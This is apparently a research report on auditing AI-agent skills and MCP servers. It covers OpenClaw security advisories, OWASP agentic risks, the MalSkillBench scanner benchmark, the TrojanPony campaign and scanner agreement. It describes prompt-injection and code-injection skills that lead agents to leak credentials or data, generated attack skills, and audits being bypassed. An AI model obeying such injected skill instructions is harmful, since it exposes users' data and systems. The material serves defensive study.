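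Repeat scans look for new problems at intervals. Agent Scan, for example, can run regularly in the background on a company's machines. With a daily scan, an attacker who makes a change just after one scan has almost 24 hours before the next. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed an MCP registry for 89 days, found that prioritizing packages by their past changes left too many new changes unchecked. It recommends tying each approval to the exact content and regularly sweeping everything else. The study observed registry descriptions rather than working tools, so it can't show how often to scan a live server.

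| Change | Version pin | Hash of tool description | Repeat scan |
| - | - | - | - |
| New release of a local package | Holds it back | Detects it only if a description changed | Checks it at the next scan |
| New description on a remote server | No protection | Detects it | Checks it if the scanner contacts the server |
| New code on a remote server, same description | No protection | No protection | May detect it by calling the tool |
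| New text on a linked page | No protection | No protection | Checks it only if the scanner follows the link |

In some cases, the author can fix the problem in the last row by copying the linked instructions into the package, where a pin with a file hash will cover them. That won't work for a skill whose purpose is to read current web pages.

Controls on change also can't help if the approved version was already malicious. Infosecurity Magazine, citing the Ox Security survey, reports that 82% of MCP servers, presumably of those Ox had flagged, were malicious in the first version Ox observed, so there was no clean version to compare with a later one.

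### The host agent

The agent program, or host, determines how much damage a dangerous path can do. An auditor should start with the tools the host allows and the actions that need the user's approval. In the mail example, the user could stop the leak if the host asked for approval and showed the form's address and contents. But hosts are moving towards fewer approval requests. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans in 2026. After a change like that, an audit that assumed a person would approve each step could be out of date even if no package had changed.

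The auditor also needs to know which accounts the agent can use and what it remembers. In OpenClaw, files in the agent's workspace may survive from one session to the next, and *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026) notes that OpenClaw can also run tasks on a schedule. The agent could therefore carry out a harmful instruction days after it was saved, with no user present.

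Isolation includes the network as well as the sandbox. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of more than 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet, over 15,000 of them directly open to known attacks that let an outsider run code. These figures are second-hand, but an auditor can easily check whether a particular installation is reachable.

### Published audits of OpenClaw

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts the 470 security advisories (notices that describe security flaws) filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026.

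| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
| - | - | - |
| Gateway, which connects the other parts | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channels to messaging services | 119 | 25.3% |
| Policy on which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch, which carries out the model's tool calls | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugin and skill distribution | 28 | 6.0% |
| Four other parts | 17 | 3.6% |

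Only 6% of the advisories concerned the distribution of plugins and skills, while the gateway alone had seven critical flaws, so a package audit leaves much of the agent unexamined. The low share doesn't mean packages are a minor risk, because the counts depend on where researchers looked, and one malicious skill can reach thousands of users without an advisory.

Suwansathit and colleagues found that each part of OpenClaw made its own decisions about what to trust, with no common policy. As a result, flaws could combine, much as tools can. Three flaws, each with its own advisory and none rated critical, together allowed a model's tool call to run commands on the host machine. OpenClaw also didn't enforce isolation itself, so the strength of its sandbox depended on how the user had configured the container software. An auditor who checks only that the sandbox is on could miss a container with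 access to the user's whole disk.

Other researchers attacked a running agent instead of sorting reports. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) includes 205 attack tests on a variant called QClaw, and 113 of them succeeded (55.1%). The overall rate depends on the choice of tests, so the breakdown is more useful. Twelve of the 14 attempts to obtain credentials worked, as did 80% of attempts to send data out. QClaw was therefore weak at two of the steps a leak requires, whichever packages the user installed.

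*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports 617 security findings across six prominent open-source projects. It treats the count as a lower bound and as a sign that many agent systems lack even the basic security an audit depends on. The total alone doesn't show how serious the findings are.

Nian and colleagues also argue that an auditor should check the agent's records. After an incident, the records should show what the agent did, in what context, whether it broke a rule and which component was responsible, and nobody should be able to alter them unnoticed. One missing field can make a rule impossible to check. In the mail example, a log that recorded the form's submission but not its contents could not show whether any mail had leaked. Their system checks each action before it runs and keeps a tamper-evident record, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Speed is therefore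 not a good reason to go without such records, though full logs of a user's mail would create a privacy risk.

Each of these audits covers part of the problem. The survey *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) finds that most studies of OpenClaw examine particular attacks or isolated components, and that risks across the agent's whole life cycle have not been studied enough.

### OWASP's list for auditors

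*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) offers a broader checklist of ten risks and links most of them to real incidents. The list doesn't specify tests, so the questions below are what each entry implies an auditor should ask.

| OWASP entry | Question for the auditor |
| - | - |
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Can outside text change the agent's objective? |
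| ASI02 Tool misuse | Can the agent use a legitimate tool destructively? |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Which credentials does the agent inherit, and what do they open? |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Who supplies each component, and can it change during use? |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Can written text lead the agent to run code? |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | What can write to memory, and how long does it last? |
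| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Can the agent verify who sent a message? |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | Can one false result spread through later steps? |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | Does an approval request show the real action, or only the agent's explanation? |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | Would anyone notice concealed or self-directed actions, and could they stop them? |

According to SC Media, OWASP's recommended protections include lists of approved components, sandboxes, inventories of the software and AI components in use, and rapid "kill switches". Shah's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2026)* summarises the advice on credentials as short-lived access limited to the task. OWASP also recommends signed manifests, which list a package's contents and carry a cryptographic signature. A signature can confirm who published a package and that nobody has altered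 it since, but a malicious publisher can sign a package too.

Only ASI04 is mainly about where packages come from. Most of the other questions can only be answered by examining the actual agent, with its accounts, memory and settings, so a marketplace can't answer them for a user. The list also doesn't specify how much testing each risk requires. An auditor could report having covered ASI01 after trying one injected message or a thousand.

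## How do malware scanners and agent-specific tools compare on the same test?

Most tests so far used a few hundred skills, and each research group chose its own. In June 2026, Guo and colleagues published *MalSkillBench*, a much larger set of 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. They used it to test VirusTotal, agent-specific scanners, scanners for ordinary software packages and prompt-injection filters.

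### How Guo and colleagues built the benchmark

The benchmark sorts attacks by vector (code injection, prompt injection or mixed), by the fifteen behaviours described earlier, and by placement in the skill. Each of the 108 possible combinations is a cell.

| Vector | Behaviours | Placements | Cells |
| - | - | - | - |
| Code injection | 9 | 4: a new script, a new function in an existing script, inside an existing function, a code block in SKILL.md | 36 |
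| Prompt injection | 15 | 3: the whole skill, one to three sentences, hidden text | 45 |
| Mixed | 9 | 3: the text has the agent prepare a downloaded file, a settings file or fetched content for a script | 27 |

Real attacks fall into only a few of these cells, so Guo and colleagues generated 3,214 of the malicious skills. They added 703 that attackers had published and 27 from existing scanners' test suites.

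Guo and colleagues based the generated skills on known attacks, using a version of the open model Qwen3.5 that no longer refuses harmful requests. For each skill, they gave the model two examples from a collection of 3,026 malicious Python packages and 20,961 prompt-injection texts, along with a popular harmless skill to use as cover. Real attackers also reuse known attacks. The malicious skill math-calculator contained the same code as an older malicious Python package, with only the attacker's address changed.

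Each generated skill then had to pass a test run:

1. The model that writes the skill also lists signs that the attack has worked, such as a connection to a certain address or a certain phrase in the agent's answer.
2. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, runs the skill in a container. It receives an ordinary request that fits the skill's advertised purpose.
3. Monitoring software records the system calls of every program that starts, and the agent's written answer.
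4. A fixed rule searches the record for the listed signs. An LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, also examines the evidence and gives its confidence that the expected behaviour occurred.
5. The skill enters the benchmark if the rule finds at least one sign or the judge's confidence is at least 0.7. Otherwise, the model receives the reason for the failure and tries again, up to three times.

Of 3,757 candidates, 85.6% passed. The rate was 94.5% for code injection and 91.9% for mixed attacks, but only 75.8% for prompt injection. Successful code injections left a median of seven matching pieces of evidence. Prompt injections usually left none in the system calls, so whether they passed depended mainly on the judge.

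To find real attacks, Guo and colleagues took names from public security reports, looked for other skills by the same accounts, and recovered deleted skills from version histories. Two security researchers then checked each skill by hand. Guo and colleagues took the harmless set from ClawHub, starting with the most downloaded skills.

### Results for VirusTotal and the agent-specific tools

Guo and colleagues tested twelve configurations of these scanners. The table shows seven, with false-positive rates calculated from their counts.

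| Tool | Recall | Precision | False positives (of 4,000) | False-positive rate |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 99.5% | 4 | 0.1% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 93.2% | 82 | 2.1% |
| Sentry, static rules only | 28.7% | 67.3% | 548 | 13.7% |
| Cisco, static rules only | 35.6% | 78.5% | 384 | 9.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 86.6% | 84.6% | 620 | 15.5% |
| Cisco with a language model | 92.7% | 71.4% | 1,465 | 36.6% |
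| Sentry, full | 98.4% | 80.5% | 937 | 23.4% |

Adding a language model made the biggest difference. It raised the recall of Sentry's Skill Scanner from 28.7% with static rules alone to 98.4%, and improved Cisco's tool almost as much. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the model reading the instructions and scripts together, in light of the task. But the model also flagged many harmless skills that install helper programs or request access tokens, and Cisco's false positives almost quadrupled.

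Rules written for agents were not enough on their own to identify malicious skills. One rule-based tool, Skill Security Scan, flagged 8.7% of the malicious skills and 21% of the harmless ones, so a skill it flagged was slightly less likely to be malicious than one picked at random from the test.

AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's scanner also had high recall but many false alarms in Zhao and colleagues' smaller test, so the broad pattern doesn't seem to depend on one benchmark.

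F1 is a poor guide on this test because a program that flagged every skill would score 66.4%, higher than VirusTotal's 35.5%. Users would learn nothing from that program's alarms, but 851 of VirusTotal's 855 alarms were correct.

The VirusTotal result probably doesn't include Code Insight, VirusTotal's language model. Guo and colleagues list VirusTotal as a "multi-engine scan", call it an antivirus aggregator and never mention Code Insight. They also don't specify how many engines had to raise an alarm. The 21.6% is best treated as a result for the antivirus engines and is weak evidence about the screening that ClawHub uses.

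Snyk's result raises a similar question. If Guo and colleagues ran Agent Scan without its LLM judges, its full recall could be higher.

### Results by kind of attack

The next table shows recall on each vector. The rates seem to cover only the generated skills, because otherwise they wouldn't match the published totals of missed skills.

| Tool | Code injection | Prompt injection | Mixed |
| - | - | - | - |
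| Sentry, full | 99.8% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 74.8% | 99.1% |
| Cisco with a language model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 98.9% |
| Cisco, static rules only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 72.0% |

All four tools did worst on prompt injection, but Sentry's full mode, the strongest tool, hardly dropped. In the results, it found 97.6% of the prompt injections and 98.4% of all malicious skills. According to the paper's abstract, however, 98.4% is its recall on code injection and it "collapses" on prompt injection, a description that fits the other tools better.

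The hardest behaviour to detect was content manipulation (biased or false answers). AI-Infra-Guard found 35.8% of the skills that did this and Cisco's tool with a language model found 32.1%, while Sentry's full mode found more than 91% of the skills for every behaviour. Sentry's recall may be high partly because it is more likely to flag any instruction about what to write, since it also flagged almost a quarter of the harmless skills.

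Static rules worked best when an attack contained a visible chain of steps from downloading a file to running it. Cisco's rules found 77.3% of the mixed attacks built that way, but less than 21% of the prompt injections, wherever they were placed.

### Why VirusTotal did better on real attacks

VirusTotal's recall rose to 87.9% on the 703 real attacks. The last column below covers the other 3,241 malicious skills, nearly all of them generated, and is calculated from the published counts. Sentry's figure for real attacks is also calculated.

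| Tool | All malicious skills | Real attacks | Other malicious skills |
| - | - | - | - |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 7% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 18% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% | 89% |
| Cisco with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 92% |
| Sentry, full | 98.4% | about 96% | 99% |

Guo and colleagues write that testing on real attacks alone moves VirusTotal from near the bottom to the top. This is slightly overstated, because VirusTotal overtook AI-Infra-Guard but still did worse than Cisco's and Sentry's tools.

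They attribute the reversal to how little the real attacks vary. Most come from the two accounts mentioned earlier, 609 of the 703 deliver malware, and about a third target cryptocurrency. VirusTotal flagged 99.3% of the skills that deliver malware but very few of the others.

| Behaviour | Real attacks | VirusTotal | AI-Infra-Guard | Cisco with a language model | Sentry, full |
| - | - | - | - | - | - |
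| Malware delivery | 609 | 99.3% | 72.9% | 100% | 97.0% |
| Credential theft | 33 | 9.1% | 60.6% | 72.7% | 81.8% |
| Data theft | 18 | 16.7% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 83.3% |
| Privilege escalation | 15 | 6.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The few attacks on the agent itself, such as project-init, moltbookagent and autonomous-mobile-builder, had almost no effect on the overall recall.

The kind of attack explains only part of the reversal. The benchmark also includes 220 generated malware-delivery skills, and the published rates imply that VirusTotal flagged no more than about a tenth of them. A real malware-delivery skill leads to a real malicious program, which antivirus engines may already detect. The generated skills were written for the test, so their addresses and programs are unlikely to be in any threat database.

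VirusTotal also has an advantage on the real attacks because Guo and colleagues started from public security reports, so someone had already caught many of these skills or others by the same accounts. VirusTotal published one of the best-known reports itself. Once a report is published, engines can add signatures and block the addresses involved. VirusTotal's 87.9% measures its recall on well-known campaigns. Its recall on a new attack is probably closer to the 7%, though that figure may be too low because new attacks often reuse known malware.

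The results also support using both kinds of tool. AI-Infra-Guard missed 183 of the 703 real attacks, but 165 of those were malware delivery, where VirusTotal missed only four. Guo and colleagues didn't test the two together, but a marketplace that flagged every skill either tool flagged would have missed at most 22 attacks, for a recall of about 97% or more. It would also have had at most four more false positives than with AI-Infra-Guard alone. The gain would be much smaller for attacks that none of VirusTotal's engines detects.

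### Package scanners and prompt-injection filters

Guo and colleagues also tested eleven tools made for other purposes. Five scan ordinary software packages for malicious code, and six check for prompt injection or unsafe text.

| Tool | Made to check | Recall | False positives (of 4,000) |
| - | - | - | - |
| MalGuard | Packages | 15.1% | 4 |
| GuardDog (Datadog) | Packages | 15.4% | 49 |
| Bandit4Mal | Packages | 36.2% | 242 |
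| OSSGadget (Microsoft) | Packages | 97.3% | 3,587 |
| SAP | Packages | 99.5% | 3,858 |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Text | 12.9% | 6 |
| MELON | Text | 14.4% | 59 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta) | Text | 26.2% | 1,255 |
| NeMo Guardrails (NVIDIA) | Text | 96.0% | 3,478 |
| DataSentinel | Text | 99.7% | 3,979 |
| Attention Tracker | Text | 100% | 4,000 |

Each of these tools either missed most malicious skills or flagged most harmless ones. Prompt Guard 2 flagged a larger share of the harmless skills than of the malicious ones. The text filters may have been at a disadvantage because Guo and colleagues gave them SKILL.md and the scripts joined into one long input, unlike the short prompts that many such filters handle.

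Guo and colleagues tested every pairing of a package scanner with a text filter. When one alarm was enough to flag a skill, several pairs reached 100% recall, but they also flagged most or all of the harmless skills. When both tools had to agree, some pairs had no false positives, but their recall was 5% or less. The few pairs that still found 94–96% of malicious skills under that rule also flagged 80–84% of harmless ones. Guo and colleagues conclude that two separate verdicts can't show whether a skill's code and instructions fit its advertised task.

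They also added one tool of each type to AI-Infra-Guard or Sentry's full mode. When an alarm from any of the three tools was enough, Sentry's F1 stayed almost the same, at 88.5%. When all three had to agree, the false-positive rate fell to 1.2–1.6%, but recall was only about 36%.

Guo and colleagues count this last result as a failure, which it is if the aim is to catch most attacks. But the combination had higher recall and a lower false-positive rate than Snyk's Agent Scan, which scored 28.7% and 2.1% on the same test. A marketplace that blocks skills automatically might reasonably prefer the combination, because each false positive removes an honest developer's work. However, Guo and colleagues chose the best pair of extra tools after seeing the results, so the combination could do worse on new skills.

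### Weaknesses of the benchmark

Generated skills make up 81% of the malicious set and are spread roughly evenly across the cells. This lets readers see where a tool fails, but it also makes overall recall depend on which cells the researchers chose. About a quarter of the malicious skills attack the agent's reasoning, compared with 1.7% of real attacks, so overall recall doesn't predict how many attacks a tool would catch on ClawHub today.

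The evidence for prompt injection is weaker than the term "runtime-verified" suggests. The judge chooses between three outcomes: the agent's behaviour changed as the attacker intended, the agent recognised and refused the attack, or the agent behaved normally. A skill enters the benchmark if the judge chooses either of the first two. A refusal shows only that the agent recognised the attack, not that the attack works, though it still makes sense to label the skill malicious because another agent might obey it. Including refused attacks may also make the test easier for tools that use a language model, since another model has already spotted these attacks.

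Guo and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini both as the judge and to run AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's scanner. This could give those two tools an advantage if the model tends to recognise the same attacks in both roles. Sentry's scanner used Claude Haiku 4.5 and found more of the prompt injections, so the results don't show a clear advantage, but the tools differ in too many other ways to rule one out.

Two human reviewers checked 300 of the generated skills, 100 for each vector, and agreed with every label. If the checks were sound, the true error rate is probably below 1% overall and below 3% for prompt injection. However, the reviewers could see the automated system's evidence file, so they did not judge the skills independently of it.

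The harmless labels are based on the skills' popularity and ClawHub's screening, which relies on Code Insight. The set is therefore unlikely to include harmless skills that Code Insight wrongly flagged as malicious. This may have helped keep VirusTotal's false positives at four, although the antivirus engines can disagree with Code Insight.

Some of the skills labelled harmless may also be malicious, in which case a tool was right to flag them. But such labelling errors can't explain most of the false positives. Zhao and colleagues confirmed that roughly 1% of skills on ClawHub were malicious. At that rate, the set would contain about 40 malicious skills, compared with Sentry's 937 false positives.

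The generated malicious skills took their names, descriptions and layout from skills on SkillsMP, while the harmless skills came from ClawHub. A tool's results could therefore reflect differences between the marketplaces as well as the attacks. Running each tool on the original SkillsMP skills and on their malicious versions would separate the two effects, because each pair would differ mainly in the attack.

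### TrojanPony: a conventional trojan inside skills

A campaign from later in 2026 shows how a familiar kind of malware can get past agent-specific audits. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) summarises *TrojanPony*, a 26 November report by the security company AIR Security.

Since July, an attacker had been publishing "improved" copies of popular skills for coding agents, including ponytail, which tells an agent to write as little code as possible. According to Clubic's *De faux plugins pour Claude Code volent des mots de passe*, the attacker copied nine skills, kept their normal functions and added a hidden Windows program. The program was a genuine update tool for the text editor Notepad++, but it loaded a malicious file bundled with it. That file installed MopsStealer, a trojan that can download further programs to steal passwords.

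AIR counted 487 public code repositories that still contained the malware on 26 November. IT之家 gives the breakdown:

| Type of repository | Number |
| - | - |
| Surviving copies of the malicious skills | 413 |
| A fake PC version of the game GTA VI, and copies of it | 51 |
| Legitimate repositories that the attacker had broken into | 20 |
| Fake AI desktop applications | 3 |

Infobae's *Alertan sobre plugins falsos de Claude Code que esconden troyanos* (2026) cautions that the number of repositories doesn't show how many computers the trojan infected. The repositories' stars were not a reliable sign of safety either. Five of the repositories had a total of 2,482 stars, which AIR believes the attacker probably bought.

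The skills.sh directory listed one fake copy of ponytail with a "PASS" from three audits, by Gen Agent Trust Hub, Socket and Snyk. AIR saw it there on 26 and 29 November. Clubic reports that the security company Trail of Bits got test skills past all three audits in June.

We can't calculate a miss rate from the passes, because nobody has published how many malicious skills the same audits stopped. AIR also has a commercial interest in existing checks failing, since its own product screens skills, plugins and MCP servers before an agent uses them (SiliconANGLE, *AIR Security launches with $50M to build a firewall for AI agents*, 2026). But the listing publicly shows the results of named audits, and those results are consistent with the benchmark, where Snyk's scanner missed 23% of the real attacks.

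A hash lookup at VirusTotal would not have helped, because nobody had submitted the malicious files. A general malware scanner could still have been useful, since Clubic and Infobae both list an alert from Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, as a possible sign of infection. But Microsoft may have added that detection after the audits, so the alert doesn't prove that Defender would have caught the skill in time.

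Comparing the skill's purpose with its contents would have given a more direct warning. A skill that tells an agent to write less code has no obvious need for a Windows program, and even less need to run one with administrator rights, as the plugin version did. An auditor could have questioned the program without knowing it was malicious.

In July 2026, The Hacker News reported on a campaign similar to TrojanPony called FakeGit, which had nearly 7,600 malicious repositories. More than 800 of them posed as AI skills or MCP servers and delivered SmartLoader, a program that installs other malware.

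*MalSkillBench*'s generated skills can't show how well a tool would detect a Windows trojan like MopsStealer, because Guo and colleagues tested each candidate skill in a container with Linux monitoring tools, where a Windows program would not normally run.

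## How can an audit method be validated?

A recall or false-positive rate is only as accurate as the labels used to calculate it. Researchers who need thousands of labelled skills have three main ways to get them: adopt a marketplace's own verdicts, ask experts to read the skills, or run the skills and record what happens. Each method produces different kinds of errors, so the same audit can score well against one set of labels and poorly against another.

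### Where the labels come from

On 31 May 2026, Koc and colleagues took a snapshot of 67,453 skills on the ClawHub marketplace, with their final verdicts. A language model, almost always GPT-5.5, gave each verdict after seeing the results of ClawHub's three scanners, so measuring one of those scanners against the verdicts partly compares it with itself. Koc and colleagues call the verdicts "silver" labels and ask other researchers not to treat them as ground truth.

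A marketplace also enforces its own rules. One of the 206 skills that ClawHub rated malicious openly promotes a way to get past websites' bot checks. ClawHub has good reason to refuse it, but the skill may not harm the person who installs it. ClawHub also rated a genuine remote control for Roku televisions as suspicious because its author, a known OpenClaw maintainer, had not properly disclosed some of the ways it can receive commands.

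The absence of a flag is even weaker evidence. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 public collections of skills and security data. It accepted only 2,251 of 48,217 candidates for its harmless set, partly because many of the others had no better evidence than a clean scan.

Experts can take a skill's purpose into account. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two security researchers independently labelled 200 skills, spending 15 to 30 minutes on each, without seeing the verdicts of the tool under test. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.83, where 0 means that two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 means that they always agree. They still disagreed about some aspect of 34 skills, mostly because the code could have been either a legitimate feature or an attack. Even when experts agree on what a script does, they may not know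 why its author wrote it. In many studies, they also see only the skills that a tool has already flagged, so they can't identify what the tool missed.

A recorded run gives strong evidence that a skill is malicious, but it is more likely to catch attacks that act quickly. *Do Not Mention This to the User* limited each run to 60 seconds and confirmed 157 attacks. It later reviewed 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills it had not confirmed as malicious. About 1.9% were real attacks that needed more than one session, and 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired in time. At that rate, the 4,130 would include about 78 missed attacks. The true number could be much higher, because some of the dormant triggers may be harmful and another 94,093 skills were never run.

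The registries removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. The removals support the labels, although the operators already knew what the researchers suspected. They provide no information about attacks the researchers missed.

### What the published shares count

Published shares of "bad" skills range from 0.16% to 80%. Two large surveys report shares between these extremes. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) studied the verdicts of existing scanners. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 620 of 150,108 skills. Manual review confirmed that 400 of these were malicious, including 262 previously undisclosed ones in three registries that already had security checks.

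| Study | Skills | Share | What it counts |
| - | - | - | - |
| Wu and colleagues (BIV) | 49,943 | 80.0% | At least one mismatch between declared and actual capabilities |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 52.8% | Flagged by at least one of three scanners |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 37.8% | Rated suspicious by the marketplace |
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 | 26.1% | At least one of 14 risky patterns |
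| Holzbauer and colleagues | 62,219 | 19.3% | Flagged by at least one scanner on skills.sh |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 13.4% | At least one critical issue, according to Snyk's scanner |
| Koi | 2,857 | 12% | Judged malicious in the company's own audit |
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 | 5.2% | At least one high-severity pattern |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 | 0.9% | Flagged, run and confirmed by hand |
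| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 0.3% | Rated malicious by the marketplace |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 | 0.27% | Flagged and confirmed by hand |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 0.16% | Seen in a run and confirmed by two reviewers |

The studies cover different marketplaces and months, but the shares they report vary mostly because they count different things. The large shares are based on warnings, while the small ones are mostly based on confirmed attacks. The confirmed shares are lower bounds, since nobody reviewed the skills that the first scan missed.

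### The 26.1% in *Agent Skills in the Wild*

Liu and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, in December 2025. They kept 31,132 after removing duplicates, very short skills, non-English skills and skills whose repositories no longer existed. The 7,353 skills with missing repositories may have been malicious more often than the rest, because marketplaces and users tend to remove malicious skills.

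They then applied their own tool, SkillScan. A rule-based scanner and LLM-Guard, an open-source set of text filters, each searched for warning signs, and a finding from either made a skill a candidate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then reviewed the 12,847 candidates and made the final decision. It needed a confidence of only 0.6 to confirm a finding but 0.8 to overrule the rule-based scanner, so doubtful cases tended to stay flagged. SkillScan flagged 8,126 skills, or 26.1%.

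Liu and colleagues use "vulnerability" for deliberate attacks, insecure code and patterns that are merely dangerous. They gave each pattern a fixed severity and classified a skill by its most severe pattern.

| Severity | Skills | Share | Typical patterns | Liu and colleagues' reading |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| High | 1,619 | 5.2% | Hidden instructions, obfuscated code, collecting credentials, running a downloaded script | Likely malicious |
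| Medium | 2,522 | 8.1% | Sending data to a fixed outside address, using administrator rights | Unclear |
| Low | 3,985 | 12.8% | No fixed versions for dependencies, excessive permissions | Likely careless |

Almost half of the flagged skills therefore had only low-severity problems. The 5.2% with high-severity problems is also too high to use as the share of malicious skills, because it would include, for example, an honest installer that downloads and runs a script. When Liu and colleagues manually reviewed the 87 highest-risk skills, they found clear signs of malicious intent in 23 (26%). If the same fraction held for all 1,619 high-severity skills, about 1.4% of the collection would be malicious. The real figure is probably lower because the 87 were the worst cases.

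SkillScan performed particularly poorly on security tools. In a smaller sample, it flagged 67.4% of the skills for security testing, but in a manual review of 60 flagged ones, 68.3% behaved as legitimate security tools would. It also flagged skills with scripts more often than skills without them (40.6% against 24.2%), perhaps partly because they contained more for the rules to match.

On the 200 skills labelled by experts, SkillScan had a precision of 86.7% and a recall of 82.5%. The published margins of about five percentage points are too narrow, because they appear to be calculated from all 200 skills for both measures. Precision depends only on the 60 skills that SkillScan flagged, and recall only on the 63 that were vulnerable, so the ranges should be roughly 76–93% for precision and 71–90% for recall. Both figures measure how well SkillScan finds vulnerabilities in this broad sense,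 not how well it would find attacks.

A month later, a team with several of the same members studied the same two marketplaces and confirmed only 0.16% of skills as malicious (*Do Not Mention This to the User*). The two results are compatible because SkillScan's 26.1% estimates how many skills deserve a closer look, not how many are malicious.

### Agreement between scanners

A skill that several scanners flag may not be malicious, because scanners often share rules or language models and may all react to the same harmless feature. If the scanners were accurate and made independent mistakes, the skill would almost certainly be malicious.

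Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. Three were the directory's own, by Gen Agent Trust Hub, Snyk and Socket. The others were Cisco's Skill Scanner and an analysis the researchers built with GPT-5.3. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills (31%), but 6,032 of those were flagged by only one, and all five flagged just 33. The rate was lower (19.29%) on a larger set of 62,219 skills, probably because that figure includes only the directory's own scanners.

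Koc and colleagues found similarly little overlap among ClawHub's three scanners: VirusTotal, a set of static rules, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector. Only 468 of the 67,453 skills (0.69%) were flagged by all three, and 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one. For any pair of scanners, at most 10.4% of the skills flagged by either were flagged by both.

Raw agreement can hide this. VirusTotal and SkillSpector gave the same result, flag or no flag, for 53.3% of skills. Given how often each one raised a flag, chance alone would have produced 51.1%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

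(0.533 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511) ≈ 0.045

The kappa values for the other two pairs were 0.054 and 0.082.

Koc and colleagues attribute the scanners' disagreement to differences in what they examine. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills with a malicious verdict, whereas SkillSpector flagged only 6.8% of those but 75.3% of the skills with a suspicious verdict. The explanation is reasonable in general, but the 6.8% is poor evidence for it because SkillSpector had no result for 192 of the 206 malicious skills and flagged the other 14.

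VirusTotal's results also differed between the two datasets. On ClawHub, it flagged 36.2% of the skills it had scanned in Holzbauer and colleagues' data from around March, but about 8% in Koc and colleagues' snapshot from May. One study may have recorded Code Insight's verdicts and the other the antivirus engines' results, but the marketplace and its checks had also changed between the two studies.

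Holzbauer and colleagues then tested whether flagged skills still looked suspicious when considered with the rest of their code repositories. A skill that reads cloud credentials may look alarming alone but ordinary inside a project for managing cloud servers. They drew a random sample from 8,153 combinations of a skill and a repository that both Cisco's scanner and the GPT-5.3 analysis had flagged as serious, and managed to examine 2,887. A language model compared each skill with the project's documentation and some of its code. The skill's purpose matched the project at least moderately in about 72% of cases, and only 15 cases (0.52%) remained suspicious.

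If that result is even roughly right, agreement between two scanners was nearly always a false alarm. But the repository check could clear a malicious skill inside a respectable project, because it counted a case as suspicious only when the repository itself looked malicious. TrojanPony's author had created that situation by breaking into 20 legitimate repositories. Holzbauer and colleagues also found 121 skills in seven abandoned repositories that an outsider could have taken over. They left ClawHub out of the check because its skills have no linked repository, although most of the known attacks happened there. Two reviewers judged a further sample of 18 flagged repositories harmless, but that sample is too small to settle the matter.

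The 0.52% applies only to skills that two scanners had already flagged, so it is not an estimate of how many skills overall are malicious. Agreement that a skill is clean is not reliable either, since three audits passed the fake copy of ponytail.

### Leakage between training and test data

A detector that learns from labelled examples can score well by matching near-copies of skills in its training data. This problem, called leakage, is a particular risk here because both attackers and researchers produce skills from templates. Wang and colleagues collected 8,414 malicious skills, but only 7,539 remained after they removed copies and versions that differed only in formatting. The same step reduced the number of malicious skills in *MalSkillBench* from 3,944 to 3,430.

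Wang and colleagues grouped the remaining malicious skills by similar structure into 4,588 families. They also excluded 34 skills that one source labelled malicious and another harmless. The final benchmark has 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) count 4,575 families in *SkillScreen*, probably because they use the slightly smaller set left after exclusions.

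SkillScreen is a small language model that Huang and colleagues trained on this benchmark. It reads only SKILL.md and returns a score for the statement "This AI agent skill is malicious." They tested it on three splits, which are ways of dividing the skills into training and test data:

- The source-balanced random split draws both parts from the same sources. About half of the malicious test skills belong to families that also appear in training.
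- The structural split keeps each malicious family entirely in one part, so every attack in the test has an unfamiliar structure.
- The source split reserves three whole sources for the test.

The table also includes a classifier by Wang and colleagues based only on which words and word pairs a skill contains. Its macro-F1 is the average of its F1 scores for malicious and harmless skills.

| Split | Word classifier, macro-F1 | SkillScreen at default threshold | SkillScreen's false-positive rate at 99% recall |
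| - | - | - | - |
| Source-balanced random | 0.921 | – | 6.6% |
| Structural | 0.916 | 95.6% recall, 3.3% false positives | 22.6% |
| Source | 0.665 | 97.3% recall, 36.0% false positives | 50.5% |

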